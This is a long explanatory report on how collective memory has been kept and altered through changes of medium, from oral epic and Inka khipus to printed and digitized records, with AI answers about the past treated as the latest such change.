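# What past changes in record-keeping teach about AI and collective memory

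## How societies keep collective memory, and where AI systems now stand

Collective memory is a group's shared understanding of its past, together with the practices and records that preserve it. It includes family stories, school textbooks, a church's calendar of saints and state archives. Over roughly five thousand years, people have moved large parts of this memory from speech to writing, from manuscript to print, and from paper to digital files. Each time, some of it was lost and some was changed.

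Another change began in late 2022, when AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language reached a mass public. People who would once have opened a book or a list of web pages now often read a single answer written by an AI system. In this report, "AI mediation" means learning about the past from an AI system's answer instead of from the records themselves. The earlier changes are useful for comparison because historians can look back at them and work out what went missing.

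### What makes memory collective

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945) gave the idea of collective memory its modern form in his 1925 book *Les cadres sociaux de la mémoire* ("The Social Frameworks of Memory"). As Erll (2011) explains in *The Invention of Cultural Memory*, Halbwachs held that even private recollection depends on other people, whereas Freud and Bergson had treated memory as something that happens inside one person. Other people who were present can help us remember. More basically, we learn from others the language, the calendar and the sense of what matters that we use to sort our own experience. Erll's example is Robinson Crusoe, who has a collective memory even alone on his island because he still thinks in the ways of the English middle class. Kaspar Hauser, a nineteenth-century German youth who allegedly grew up without human contact, would have had no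 collective memory.

Halbwachs also held that groups rebuild the past more than they retrieve it. They remember what suits their present needs and their picture of themselves, so a memory is largely "a reconstruction of the past achieved with data borrowed from the present". Each reconstruction builds on earlier ones that people had already altered. Anyone judging an AI answer against collective memory is therefore usually comparing it with another retelling rather than a faithful memory.

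The historian Marc Bloch, a colleague of Halbwachs at Strasbourg, objected that the idea of collective memory applied concepts from individual psychology to groups, which have no minds. Halbwachs answered that a group's memory exists only in its members, each of whom has a particular viewpoint on it. Later scholars have conceded more to Bloch. Erll's introduction to the handbook *Cultural Memory Studies* (Erll and Nünning 2008) describes "collective memory" as a working metaphor. In "Communicative and Cultural Memory" (2008), the Egyptologist Jan Assmann writes that groups do not have a memory but make themselves one from monuments, museums, libraries and archives. Read that way, the term refers to people and the things they use to remind one another, and does not assume a group mind.

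### Living memory and kept memory

Halbwachs sharply separated lived memory from written history, which he thought begins when memory fades. Jan Assmann wanted to study both together, so he divided collective memory into two kinds.

*Communicative memory* is passed on in everyday talk. It has no institutions or specialists, and it reaches back about eighty years, the span of three generations who can speak to each other. (Assmann's earlier essay *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* put the limit at a hundred years at most.) *Cultural memory* reaches much further back, because people have put it into texts, rituals, images and buildings that outlast any speaker. It needs institutions to keep it and trained people, such as priests, bards, rabbis, scholars and clerks, to interpret it. In traditional Rwanda, the specialists who knew the scripts of the royal rituals by heart ranked among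 the highest notables of the kingdom, and they could be put to death for a mistake.

The anthropologist Jan Vansina, who studied oral societies in Africa, called the period between the two the "floating gap". People there knew a good deal about recent generations and about the origins of the world and the tribe, but very little about the time in between, and the gap moved forward as the generations passed. According to Assmann, literate societies also have this gap, but on its far side they have dates from schoolbooks and monuments instead of myths of origin. The Second World War is now reaching the near edge of the gap. Someone who was eighteen when it ended is ninety-nine in 2026, and before long everything anybody knows about the war will come from records and other people's interpretations of them.

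AI systems fall on both sides of this division. People consult them in casual conversation, much as they might ask an older relative, but their answers come mostly from texts, many produced by the institutions and specialists of cultural memory.

In an essay for Erll and Nünning's handbook, the literary scholar Aleida Assmann further divided cultural memory into canon and archive. The *canon* is the small part of the past that a society actively uses, such as the scriptures it recites, the plays it stages and the events it teaches to children. The *archive* is what it keeps without actively using. Her example is a museum, which shows a few prized objects in its galleries and stores many more in the cellar. Canonical works have been selected, are highly valued, and are meant to last across generations. Archived material has lost its original use and audience. It is catalogued and available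 but inert until someone interprets it, a task she assigns to researchers and artists.

Material moves both ways between the canon and the archive. Scholars bring forgotten documents back into use, and once-revered authors drop out of the syllabus. Archivists also select what to keep, and Assmann notes that their selections have excluded people by class, race and gender. She distinguishes two ways a society can forget. It can destroy material, by censoring it or throwing it out, or it can neglect material until it falls out of attention, in which case it can still be recovered.

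In 2008, she described a growing rift between how much digital media can store and how much people, whose capacity has not changed, can take in. AI summaries are one response to that rift. When a system finds an obscure scanned letter and uses it in an answer, it does part of what she left to researchers and artists, quickly and for anyone who asks.

### The changes of medium

Most of the historical cases come from five changes in record-keeping. The dates are approximate and mark when each new medium took hold, not when the old one ended.

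- **Speech to writing, from about 3300 BCE.** Scribes in Mesopotamia and Egypt began to keep accounts and, several centuries later, to write down literature and ritual. Other regions followed at very different times.
- **Roll to codex, first to fifth centuries CE.** Readers around the Mediterranean moved from the scroll to the codex, a stack of leaves fastened along one edge, which is the form of the modern book. In late antiquity scribes also copied many texts from papyrus onto tougher parchment.
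- **Manuscript to print, from about 1450 in Europe.** Johannes Gutenberg printed with movable metal type in Mainz. Printers in East Asia had been using carved wooden blocks since at least the eighth century.
- **Paper to microfilm, from the 1930s.** Libraries photographed newspapers and books at a greatly reduced size, to save space and to spare fragile paper.
- **Paper to digital files, from the 1970s.** The work began with small collections of typed-in texts. Mass scanning of library books followed in the 2000s.

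Digital records now include *born-digital* ones, which never had another form, as well as *digitized* ones, which began on paper or film. *The digital turn in memory studies* (Mandolessi, 2023) takes this distinction from the web historian Niels Brügger. Web pages are the only record of much of recent life. A computer stores each page as code that software must turn back into a page, so the record depends on working software as well as a surviving copy. The media scholar Andrew Hoskins thinks the shift to digital records ends collective memory as such, but Mandolessi disagrees.

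No new medium replaced the old one quickly. People went on memorizing texts for many centuries alongside writing. According to Jan Assmann, a typical Egyptian temple library held no more books than its priests could know by heart. India's Brahmins avoided writing down their sacred texts and relied on trained memory. Assmann suspects they did this to keep the texts secret from the uninitiated, though the reason usually given was that copyists make mistakes. Rolls also stayed in use long after the codex arrived. The English Exchequer kept its yearly accounts on parchment rolls until the 1830s, and Jewish scribes still write Torah scrolls by hand. Two centuries after Gutenberg, poets were circulating their verse in manuscript. The first few years of AI answers are therefore limited evidence of where the change will end.

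### How an AI system produces an answer about the past

Maurice Halbwachs died in the Buchenwald concentration camp on 16 March 1945, after the Nazis deported him the previous August. If somebody asks an AI system where and when he died, it can reach an answer in two ways.

The first uses only a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

1. Developers gather a very large body of text from web pages, books and other sources, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
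2. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. The software compares the prediction with the token that really comes next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, so that the right token becomes more probable. Further training on examples and ratings then shapes how the model responds to questions.
3. The finished model consists of those parameters. It contains no shelf of documents. Facts that many texts repeat leave a strong pattern, and a fact from a single parish register may leave next to none.
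4. When the question arrives, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, until the answer is complete.

If enough of the training text mentioned Halbwachs's death, "Buchenwald" will be the likely continuation of a sentence about where he died. But nothing in the procedure links that word to the pages it was learned from. A model may reproduce a famous passage word for word without any record of where it appeared. It can also produce a reference, but it generates that token by token like everything else, so the cited book or article may not exist.

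The second way adds retrieval, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question so the model can base its answer on them.

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns documents from the web or from some other collection.
3. Software places passages from these documents in the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes its answer token by token as before, but the passages now strongly affect which tokens are probable. The system attaches links to the documents.

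Only in this case can a reader open a document behind the answer. The reader can check the answer against that document, but a link doesn't guarantee that a sentence came from the linked page, because the model still draws on patterns from its training. The page may also be a retelling. For Halbwachs, it would probably be an encyclopedia entry or a scholar's chapter, several steps removed from any document written in the camp.

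### Three separate questions

Such a paper would be a primary source, which is a record made by a participant or witness, or made at the time of the events it is used to study. People arguing about AI and the past tend to confuse three different questions about these sources.

- *Does the source still exist?* Somebody has to have kept the camp's records, in a place where others can get at them.
- *Does anyone consult it?* This could be the person asking or, in a thinner sense, a system that retrieves it for them.
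- *Does the answer report it correctly?* The date in the answer either matches the date in the record or it does not.

Whether a source survives, whether anyone reads it, and whether it is reported correctly are separate questions. A register can sit safely in an archive for decades without a single reader. An AI system can give a correct answer without anyone, human or machine, opening a source to produce it. It can also fetch the right document and misreport it. So a study of error rates measures correct reporting but not whether people still read sources, and a well-funded archive keeps sources safe but may not change anyone's habits. Aleida Assmann's two kinds of forgetting also concern different questions, since destruction removes the source and neglect leaves it in place but unread.

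### How many people use AI systems for information

The available figures include questions of every kind, from train times and rashes to the Second World War, so they give only an upper limit on how often people use AI to learn about the past.

Many people could already be using AI systems to learn about history. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes a survey that Simon and two colleagues ran for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of respondents now use a standalone system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every week. The share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Researching a topic (24%) and answering factual questions (18%) were among the most common uses, and most questions about history would fall under these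 two. Asked why they use these systems, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that the information was more reliable than elsewhere. Still, three quarters of those who had asked an AI system factual questions trusted the answers.

Many people see AI answers without looking for them, because search engines now place them above the list of links or in place of it. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used such an answer in the past week. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59% of US adults say they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, and that 77% say they see them at least sometimes. Because these figures are based on people's own impressions, Eddy points out that the rise could mean more summaries, more people noticing them, or both.

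Google reports larger numbers, but they are a looser measure of use. In May 2026, the company put the monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, at more than 2.5 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That presumably includes anyone whose search brought up a summary. AI Mode, where the user converses with the search engine, had passed 1 billion. By July, the company had joined the two into a single search experience, as Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. For a great many searches, people now see an AI answer before they choose among links, and they may not go on to choose one. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October.

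Far fewer people use AI for news, but this use matters because news reports are a large part of what later historians work from. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 10% of people across 48 markets use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and that 16% of people under 35 do. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the same study's finding that 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through to the reporting. Use was higher in a British survey of 5,397 adults by the media regulator Ofcom. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports that 21% of them had used AI for news in the past month, rising to 37% of those aged 25 to 34. The longer period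 probably accounts for some of the difference from the Reuters Institute's weekly figure.

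## What is left out when a record changes form

An AI usually answers questions about the past in a few paragraphs of text, but the record behind the answer may have been a song, a page of handwriting or an hour of somebody talking. Turning that record into text drops things that nobody wrote down at the time because everyone present already knew them.

*Lost context* is whatever people needed to understand a record in its old form but cannot get from the new one. It may be part of a performance (such as a tune or a pause), the setting (who was listening and why they had come), or a skill that readers once had.

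A record can survive while the context needed to understand it is lost. Every mark in a register may still be there, but if nobody remembers what its abbreviations stood for, nobody can understand its contents. The three questions in the last section don't cover this problem. A transcript can exist, have readers and match the speaker's words exactly, and those readers can still misunderstand it because they can't hear that the speaker was joking.

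### Songs taken down in writing

In 1933 the American classicist Milman Parry went to Yugoslavia to find out how poets could have composed epics as long as Homer's without writing. Men there still sang heroic poems in coffee houses, accompanying themselves on the *gusle*, a one-stringed bowed instrument. Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded them on phonograph discs until 1935, the year Parry died.

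As Lord (1960) explains in *Singers*, a chapter of *The Singer of Tales*, a singer produced ten to twenty lines a minute, each of ten syllables with a break after the fourth. He composed the poem as he sang and had not memorized it. He used *formulas*, which are stock phrases that fit the metre and express the most common ideas. He also had stock scenes, such as the arrival of a letter or a hero putting on a disguise, which he could stretch or shorten. A boy learned all this by listening for years and then practising, much as a child learns to talk.

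The singers described it differently. Đemo Zogić, who kept a coffee house in Novi Pazar, said he had learned one song in a single night from Sulejman Makić, a singer he had hired for Ramadan, and had then sung it "word for word, and line for line". Parry had recorded both men, so Lord could compare their versions. *Songs and the Song*, another chapter of the book, shows that Makić's hero declares who he is, while Zogić's goes in disguise and a breastplate he won in single combat identifies him. Yet earlier in the same performance, Zogić's hero had no armour and had to borrow some. When Lord recorded Zogić again seventeen years later, the song had changed little and still contained the contradiction.

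Lord did not think Zogić was lying. The singers did not think of a word or a line as a unit on a page, and a singer asked for "a word" might give a phrase or an entire song. To them, "word for word" meant the same story, properly told. Avdo Međedović, the most gifted singer Parry met, heard a song of 2,294 lines and sang it back in 6,313, with the story essentially intact. Other oral traditions, such as that of the Rwandan ritual specialists, did demand exact repetition, so Lord's findings apply to this kind of singing and not to spoken memory in general.

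The audience shaped the song as well. If the listeners grew restless, the singer cut it short. Stjepan Majstorović, a blind beggar in Bihać, would have the Muslims win the battles when he sang in Muslim company, and among Serbs he sang Serbian songs. An accurate transcript of a performance for Muslims would show the Muslim victory but not that it depended on the audience. Lord later wrote in *The Nature and Kinds of Oral Literature* that "text and context are inseparable."

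Before sound recording, the usual way to get such a poem onto paper was to have the singer dictate it, stopping after each line. *Writing and Oral Tradition*, also from Lord's 1960 book, describes how this affected the verse. In October 1934 an assassin killed King Alexander I, and a ban on singing during the mourning period meant Parry could collect only spoken recitations. Without the tune and the gusle, the singers lost the beat. Some lines had six syllables and others fourteen, and occasionally a whole sentence came out as prose. Lord saw a similar unevenness in the manuscripts of two medieval epics, the Spanish *Cid* and the Greek *Digenis Akritas*. A reader who has only the page can't easily tell whether uneven lines come from a clumsy poet or from a good one reciting without his instrument.

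Dictation could also improve a poem. A talented singer with several days to spare and no audience to hold could use everything he knew. Međedović, for example, dictated a version of "The Wedding of Smailagić Meho" that ran to about twelve thousand lines. But nothing in the finished text showed readers that it was one performance among many, and an unusual one. They came to think of it as the song itself, and of every other performance as a departure from it.

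Once printed songbooks were in circulation, some singers came to believe the book was correct and tried to memorize it. Lord counts this among the most common ways an oral tradition dies. But a singer could learn from a book without treating its text as fixed. Međedović learned his twelve-thousand-line poem from a songbook that a friend read to him, and he treated it as he would another singer's performance, expanding an eleven-line overnight stop into a long scene of hospitality.

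### Khipus and their readers

The Inka Empire, which ruled much of the Andes from about 1400 until the Spanish conquest began in 1532, kept its records on *khipus*. These are sets of coloured, knotted cords, usually hanging from a thicker one. Specialists called *khipukamayuqs* made and read them. Hundreds survive in museums, but nobody can read one in full.

Colonial officials wanted the information in the khipus, particularly the tribute accounts, and for some decades they had khipukamayuqs read them aloud. Urton (1998), in *From Knots to Narratives*, describes three steps. The khipukamayuq read the cords aloud in Quechua, Aymara or another Andean language, a bilingual interpreter translated the words into Spanish, and a scribe wrote them down. Interpreters soon settled on standard Spanish equivalents for Andean expressions, and most people involved came to believe that the two meant exactly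 the same thing. In one sixteenth-century transcript, the scribe wrote "fruit" and then changed it to "fish", and we can't tell from the page whether he, the interpreter or the khipukamayuq made the mistake.

By the 1590s, Spanish documents had almost completely replaced khipus as official records. Spaniards had also attacked the honesty and competence of the khipukamayuqs. Urton argues that khipus made after about 1600 recorded much less than Inka ones, mainly nouns and numbers instead of full sentences. He also argues that the skill of recording and reading long narratives may have died out from lack of use.

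People kept making khipus for more than four hundred years after the conquest. *Khipus, Khipu Boards, and Sacred Texts* (Hyland, Bennison and Hyland, 2022) traces one later form, a wooden board with a list of parishioners and a cord threaded through a hole beside each name. Mercedarian friars introduced it in the sixteenth century to track church attendance and other duties. On the simplest boards, a tight cord meant that the person had done what was required, and a loose one meant that they had not. In 1863, the US ambassador to Ecuador watched officials use such a board to decide whom to whip. Villagers in San Pedro de Casta, Peru, used more elaborate ones until the 1950s. Andean people thus never entirely stopped reading cords, but they lost the ability to read the older and fuller kind.

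How much of the khipus' content can be recovered depends on whether anyone besides their makers could read them. Many Spanish chroniclers and later scholars thought not, and considered the khipu a personal memory aid. In that case, the narratives were mostly in the khipukamayuqs' memories and were lost when they died. Urton thinks this unlikely, because an empire could hardly run on private notes and surviving khipus follow such uniform conventions. If he is right, the cords still hold a shared code that someone might decipher.

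Scholars can already read the numbers in khipus. L. Leland Locke worked out the base-ten knots in 1912, and computers can now search for arithmetic across whole collections. Medrano and Khosla (2024), in *How Can Data Science Contribute to Understanding the Khipu Code?*, examined 650 khipus and found internal arithmetic in 74% of them, most often a cord that records the total of a run of other cords. They also used sums to reunite two fragments of a broken khipu in Berlin. Some of the matches may be accidental, since a search is more likely to find a sum by chance in a khipu with more cords.

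Scholars can't tell from a total alone what was being counted, so they need context from elsewhere. Archaeologists found the khipus of Inkawasi with stored farm produce, which suggests what those khipus were for. In 2018 Medrano and Urton matched six khipus from the Santa Valley with a Spanish tribute census of 1670, and proposed that the side on which a cord is attached shows which half of the community a person belonged to. Most khipus have no such context. The University of St Andrews' *Ancient khipu string writing discovery upends history of Inka literacy* (2025) gives their removal to museums from the places where people used them as one reason they are so little understood.

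Machine learning has not solved this problem. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras 2026) used software to sort 619 khipus from a public database into three apparently distinct groups, but the groups reflected how, or whether, modern cataloguers had recorded the twist of the cords. A program that seemed to recognize an imperial Inka style was detecting incomplete entries. Of the 18 khipus with that label, all from one museum in Dallas, it correctly identified the 14 whose records had no knots or no data at all. Contreras therefore withdrew an earlier interpretation. The companion paper, *A KFG Re-Analysis* (Contreras 2026), examined the other large database and found groupings no better than chance, along with 34 possible new calendar khipus that nobody has yet confirmed. The khipus had lost context a second time when they were entered into a database, and the software treated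 blank fields as features of the cords.

People in the Peruvian village of Collata have kept two khipus that they say are letters about war. The anthropologist Sabine Hyland counted 95 different symbols in them, enough for a script that combines signs for words and syllables, and has proposed readings of a few family names. But Discover Magazine reports that no living person can read the cords, and that their general message has been passed down by word of mouth. An elder told Hyland that reading the khipus would show the villagers, for the first time, who they really are.

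### Interviews turned into pictures

AI systems now do conversions like these quickly and in large numbers. In *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) tested one kind. They chose a key three-minute passage from each of 82 recorded interviews with members of diaspora communities and had AI systems turn each passage into six pictures. This took at least as many steps as the conversion from the khipu to the Spanish page. Software first transcribed the speech. A language model then rewrote the first-person account in the third person and set it in the time and place the speaker was remembering, and an image model drew the result.

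They compared two pipelines. One had a language model write a single continuous summary. The other divided the work among several AI agents, which pulled out the evidence, gathered historical background, split the testimony into separate episodes and checked the facts. A further AI model scored the results on 15 measures. These covered blurred transitions between memories, stock refugee imagery in place of the speaker's own details, damage to the story or the speaker's identity, and invention that went beyond the testimony. On the written versions from which the pictures were made, the two pipelines had opposite strengths:

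| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Single summary | Separate scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear transitions between episodes | 1.69 | 4.91 |
| Scenes that are easy to picture | 2.62 | 4.82 |
| Overall course of the story | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Speaker's identity and background | 4.18 | 3.06 |
| Grounding in the testimony | 4.03 | 3.41 |

The summary blended separate memories into one smooth account. Oral historians regard that as a loss, because the way a speaker moves from one event to the next is itself evidence. Splitting the testimony into scenes kept those transitions but could break the story. One man's account of his family's journey through Mexico depended on a chain of events from corruption at an airport to a release at a karaoke bar, and the split broke that chain. In roughly two-thirds of cases, dividing the testimony made the scenes clearer but the story less faithful. In about a quarter,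 it improved both. These shares are approximate because the published counts add up to 85 cases, not 82.

Park and colleagues conclude that dividing a speaker's narrative into scenes damages it more when the narrative is stronger. That is plausible, but their test is partly circular. They measured a narrative's strength by how well the single summary preserved it, then used the same score to compare that summary with the version divided into scenes. Where the summary scored close to 5, the divided version had little room to score higher and could easily score lower.

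In the finished pictures, the differences shrank to a third of a point or less on every measure. The scene-based version produced slightly fewer clichés, but its main character was more likely to change appearance between pictures. Safety filters blocked some of the images for 16 of the interviews, so those testimonies never became full sequences. No oral historian or community member has yet judged the results. The AI judge compared each version with the transcript, not the recording, so anything lost when speech became text, such as a hesitation or a change of voice, did not affect the scores.

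### Transcripts that correct the past

AI can change a record even when its job is only to copy out the words on an old page. Libraries have long used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into searchable text, and language models can now do this or correct the errors afterwards. *Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization* (2025) cites a test in which a GPT model cut character errors in historical texts by more than 60%. It also warns that such models may "correct" dialect or old-fashioned wording that was never wrong. This can happen because language models favour probable text, and unusual spellings in old sources often look like mistakes.

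Models can also make a text look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) tested models on eighteenth-century Russian books printed in the simplified "civil" type that Peter the Great had introduced, which dropped several older letters. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, put archaic characters into 59% of the files. Models also seemed to apply different spelling rules depending on a book's subject. Newer models may make these errors less often, but a reader who sees only the transcript would have trouble spotting the added letters, because they fit most people's idea of the period.

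Handwritten texts usually have more variation to lose than those printed pages, since a medieval scribe's spelling can show where he was trained. Editors often *normalize* such texts by expanding abbreviations and regularizing spelling so that people can read and search them. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) points out that research on automatic transcription has paid little attention to the difference between copying a manuscript and normalizing it. It cites a warning from 2025 that normalization can systematically erase variation that matters to historians and linguists.

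The usual tests of OCR correction may miss some of what a system changes. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) states that historical documents are primary sources whose wording should be preserved. But the competition's main aim is to make documents searchable, so it normalizes the texts before scoring them. That is reasonable for a search index, where one wrong letter can hide a name, but it also means that a system loses no points for altering anything the normalization removes.

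### Keeping the recording beside the new version

A new form can make it possible to check a claim, as well as take context away. Nobody could have tested Zogić's claim in the coffee house, but Lord could test it using the phonograph discs and the printed texts kept with them. An AI picture or transcript might be useful in the same way, as long as people can correct it and go back to what it was made from.

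Zhang (2026), in *Visual Reconstruction as Memory Negotiation*, proposes a procedure for oral history, meant for places that have few surviving photographs:

1. One or more people describe a scene they remember, such as a building that no longer stands.
2. An AI system draws a first draft from the description.
3. The narrators say what is wrong or missing, and the system revises the picture over several rounds.
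4. If there are several witnesses, they compare their versions and discuss the differences.
5. An archive keeps the final pictures, the drafts, and notes on what the witnesses agreed on, doubted or disputed.

The draft picture gives people something to correct. A woman might not think to mention which side of the yard the well was on until she sees it shown on the wrong side. An ordinary interview might never have brought out that part of her story's context. Keeping a record of the disagreements also prevents the last picture from being treated as the only version of the memory, as a dictated text came to be treated as the only version of a song.

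Zhang has not yet evaluated the method. The risk is that a detailed picture can look like evidence, and a witness who has studied one may begin to remember the picture instead of the event. The order of the steps gives some protection, because the narrators speak before they see any pictures. But the archive Zhang describes contains images and notes but not the recording of that first conversation. It should include the recording, which is the only version that the pictures cannot have influenced.

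The same arrangement would suit old manuscripts, although Zhang deals only with images. An archive could show the photographed page next to a literal transcript and a normalized one, with every change marked. Readers could then search by modern spelling and check it against the scribe's. If an institution discards the original after copying it, readers can check only what the copy captured.

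## Which records are carried over into a new medium

Most records are never copied, because copying costs money. In the Middle Ages it took weeks of a scribe's time and the skins of many animals. Today it takes a scanner, someone to run it, and often a payment to the copyright owner. A record survives a change of medium only if someone pays to copy it. *Selection* is the combined result of people's choices about what to copy.

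Records that aren't copied stay in the old medium, sometimes for centuries, but fewer people look for them there, and eventually a fire or a house clearance may destroy them. Usually nobody has decided to get rid of them. A scribe who copied one romance and not another, for example, was only doing the job somebody had paid for.

### Losing a copy and losing a work

A *work* is a text in the abstract, and a *document* is one physical or digital copy of it. If a romance exists in forty manuscripts and one of them burns, the world has lost a document but still has the work. *Beowulf* survives in a single manuscript, which a library fire scorched in 1731. A slightly worse fire would have destroyed the work as well.

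Historians can count surviving documents, but works that have disappeared completely are hard to count. Medieval library catalogues mention some lost works, and presumably nobody mentioned many of the others. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of lost works with a method from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest always miss some species, and they estimate how many from the number they saw only once or twice. Kestemont's team treated each work as a species and each surviving document as a sighting of it.

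"Forgotten Books" covers heroic and chivalric stories, such as the romances of King Arthur, in six languages (Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish). It counts 799 works in 3,648 documents. The count includes only handwritten copies made before a cut-off date for each language, about 1450 for French and as late as 1600 for Irish. A manuscript containing several stories counts once for each story. Fragments also count, and many survive because people reused the parchment. Bookbinders put strips of it in the spines of other books, and somebody stiffened a bishop's mitre with part of a Norse manuscript.

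### Estimating how many works are missing

The method is called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, one of the team. For all six languages together, it works like this:

1. Count the works that survive in exactly one document. There are 326.
2. Count the works that survive in exactly two. There are 143.
3. Square the first number and divide by twice the second. 326² ÷ (2 × 143) is about 372, which is the estimated number of works with no surviving document.
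4. Add the 799 known works, for an original total of about 1,170. The known works are 68% of that.

(The full formula also multiplies the result of step 3 by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of documents. With 3,648 documents this makes almost no difference.)

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that works left an average of *m* surviving copies each, and that the number varied from work to work only by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare random events, the number of works with one copy should be *m* times the number with none, and the number with two copies should be *m*/2 times the number with one. Since 326 works have one surviving copy and 143 have two, *m* is 2 × 143 ÷ 326, or about 0.877. Dividing 326 by 0.877 gives the 372 missing works.

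In reality, some works were much more popular than others. The ones with no surviving copies were probably obscure to begin with, so their average would have been below 0.877, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger answer. So 372 is a lower bound on the number of works lost, and 68% is an upper bound on the share that survived. If the missing works were about as likely to survive as those we have in one copy, the estimate should be close to the truth. Statistical uncertainty gives the survival estimate a range of 63% to 74%.

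"Lost" here means only that no copy from 1600 or earlier is known. Kestemont and colleagues left out eight Irish tales, including *Buile Shuibhne* ("The Frenzy of Sweeney"), because every surviving copy dates from after 1600. If such a tale once had earlier manuscripts, the formula counts it as missing, although anyone can still read it. Some of the 372 may therefore survive in later copies, and others may be uncatalogued in a library.

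An extension of the method estimates how many documents once existed by calculating how many more would have to be found before every work had at least two. The result is about 37,000, which implies an original total of roughly 40,600 and a survival rate of 9%. Book historians had already reached a similar figure by checking which books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist. They estimated a survival rate of about 7% for manuscripts in the Holy Roman Empire. Those catalogues came from relatively protected collections and often left out cheaper books. Neither method is perfect, but their weaknesses are different, which makes the agreement more convincing.

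So about nine-tenths of the copies disappeared, but only about a third of the stories.

### Why some literatures lost more than others

The overall figures hide large differences between the six languages:

| Language | Surviving documents | Surviving works | Works in one copy | Works in two copies | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
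| Dutch | 167 | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 7.5% |
| English | 176 | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 4.9% |
| French | 1,473 | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5.4% |
| German | 1,088 | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 295 | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 16.9% |
| Irish | 449 | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19.2% |

French has more than three times as many surviving documents as Irish and five times as many as Icelandic. Yet it seems to have lost nearly half its works, about 193 of 415, while Irish lost about a fifth. Kestemont and colleagues attribute part of the difference to *evenness*, which is how equally copies are spread over works. French scribes made many copies of the favourites and very few of everything else, while copies in Ireland and Iceland were spread more equally.

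Two literatures could each have ten works and a hundred copies in total, yet lose different numbers of works if half the copies were destroyed at random. If every work had ten copies, all ten works would almost certainly survive, because a work disappears only if all its copies do. If one favourite had 91 copies and the other nine works had one each, four or five works would probably be lost.

Ecologists calculate evenness from an *effective number*, in this case of works. One version squares each work's share of all the copies, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. This gives 10 for the first literature and about 1.2 for the second, because almost all of the second's copies are of the favourite. Evenness is then (effective number − 1) ÷ (actual number − 1), which runs from 0, where one work has practically all the copies, to 1, where all works have the same number. The first literature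 scores 1 and the second about 0.02.

Evenness can't explain all the differences in the table. A far larger share of documents also survived in Irish and Icelandic than in French, and this alone would have saved many works. German copies were much less evenly spread than Irish ones, but German works survived about as well, probably because so many German documents survived.

Kestemont and colleagues suggest that isolation may help keep copies evenly spread across a literature's works, much as islands often have a more even mix of species than the mainland. In their simulations, people copied stories from one another, and the copies were more evenly spread when each person had fewer contacts. They did not test this on medieval data, because nobody knows how many people could read or how they were connected. English fits the idea poorly, since it comes from an island and has the lowest survival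 rate of all. Adding the romances that people in England wrote in French raises the rate from 39% to 52%, which is still low.

Printing may also have affected which stories survived, since old manuscripts of a story could seem less worth keeping once it was available as a printed book. In Iceland and Ireland, printing had little effect on manuscript copying, which continued for centuries and may be part of the reason stories there survived.

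### A library that copied and banned

Selection can also be deliberate. In 1772 the Qianlong emperor of China's Qing dynasty ordered a vast collection of the country's books, the *Siku Quanshu* ("Complete Library in Four Sections"). Local officials gathered books from families and private libraries and sent them to a central office, where editors decided what to do with each one. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, give the approximate results:

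- The editors had about 3,500 works copied in full.
- They listed about 6,700 more in the catalogue without copying them.
- They banned about 3,100.

Only about a quarter of the works got a place in the new library, and nearly as many were banned. The other 6,700 were not forbidden, but the project made no new copies of them, so their survival depended on copies people already had. More than 3,800 scholars worked on the project, and scribes eventually wrote out seven sets by hand. The Library of Congress' *Si ku quan shu* lists 36,304 volumes in 6,144 boxes for the set from the emperor's summer residence.

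The search for books to put in the library also supplied the censors. Schneider (2024) explains in *Forbidden Books* that about two years into the project, the emperor told collectors to send in any books with offensive passages. The Qing rulers were Manchus, and many older Chinese books described their ancestors as barbarians. One book that officials submitted for inspection described these ancestors as "fond of stealing". In the worst cases, the censors also destroyed the printing blocks and even inscriptions in stone.

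Fewer books were destroyed than banned, however. Schneider points out that officials handed in nearly 3,000 books for examination, and that the censors burned some completely and others only in part. Many of the books on the censors' lists still exist, and one modern series reprints 634 of them. Chinese publishing helped them survive because most books were printed from carved wooden blocks. These were cheap enough for small private publishers all over the country to use, so the state could not seize every copy in one place.

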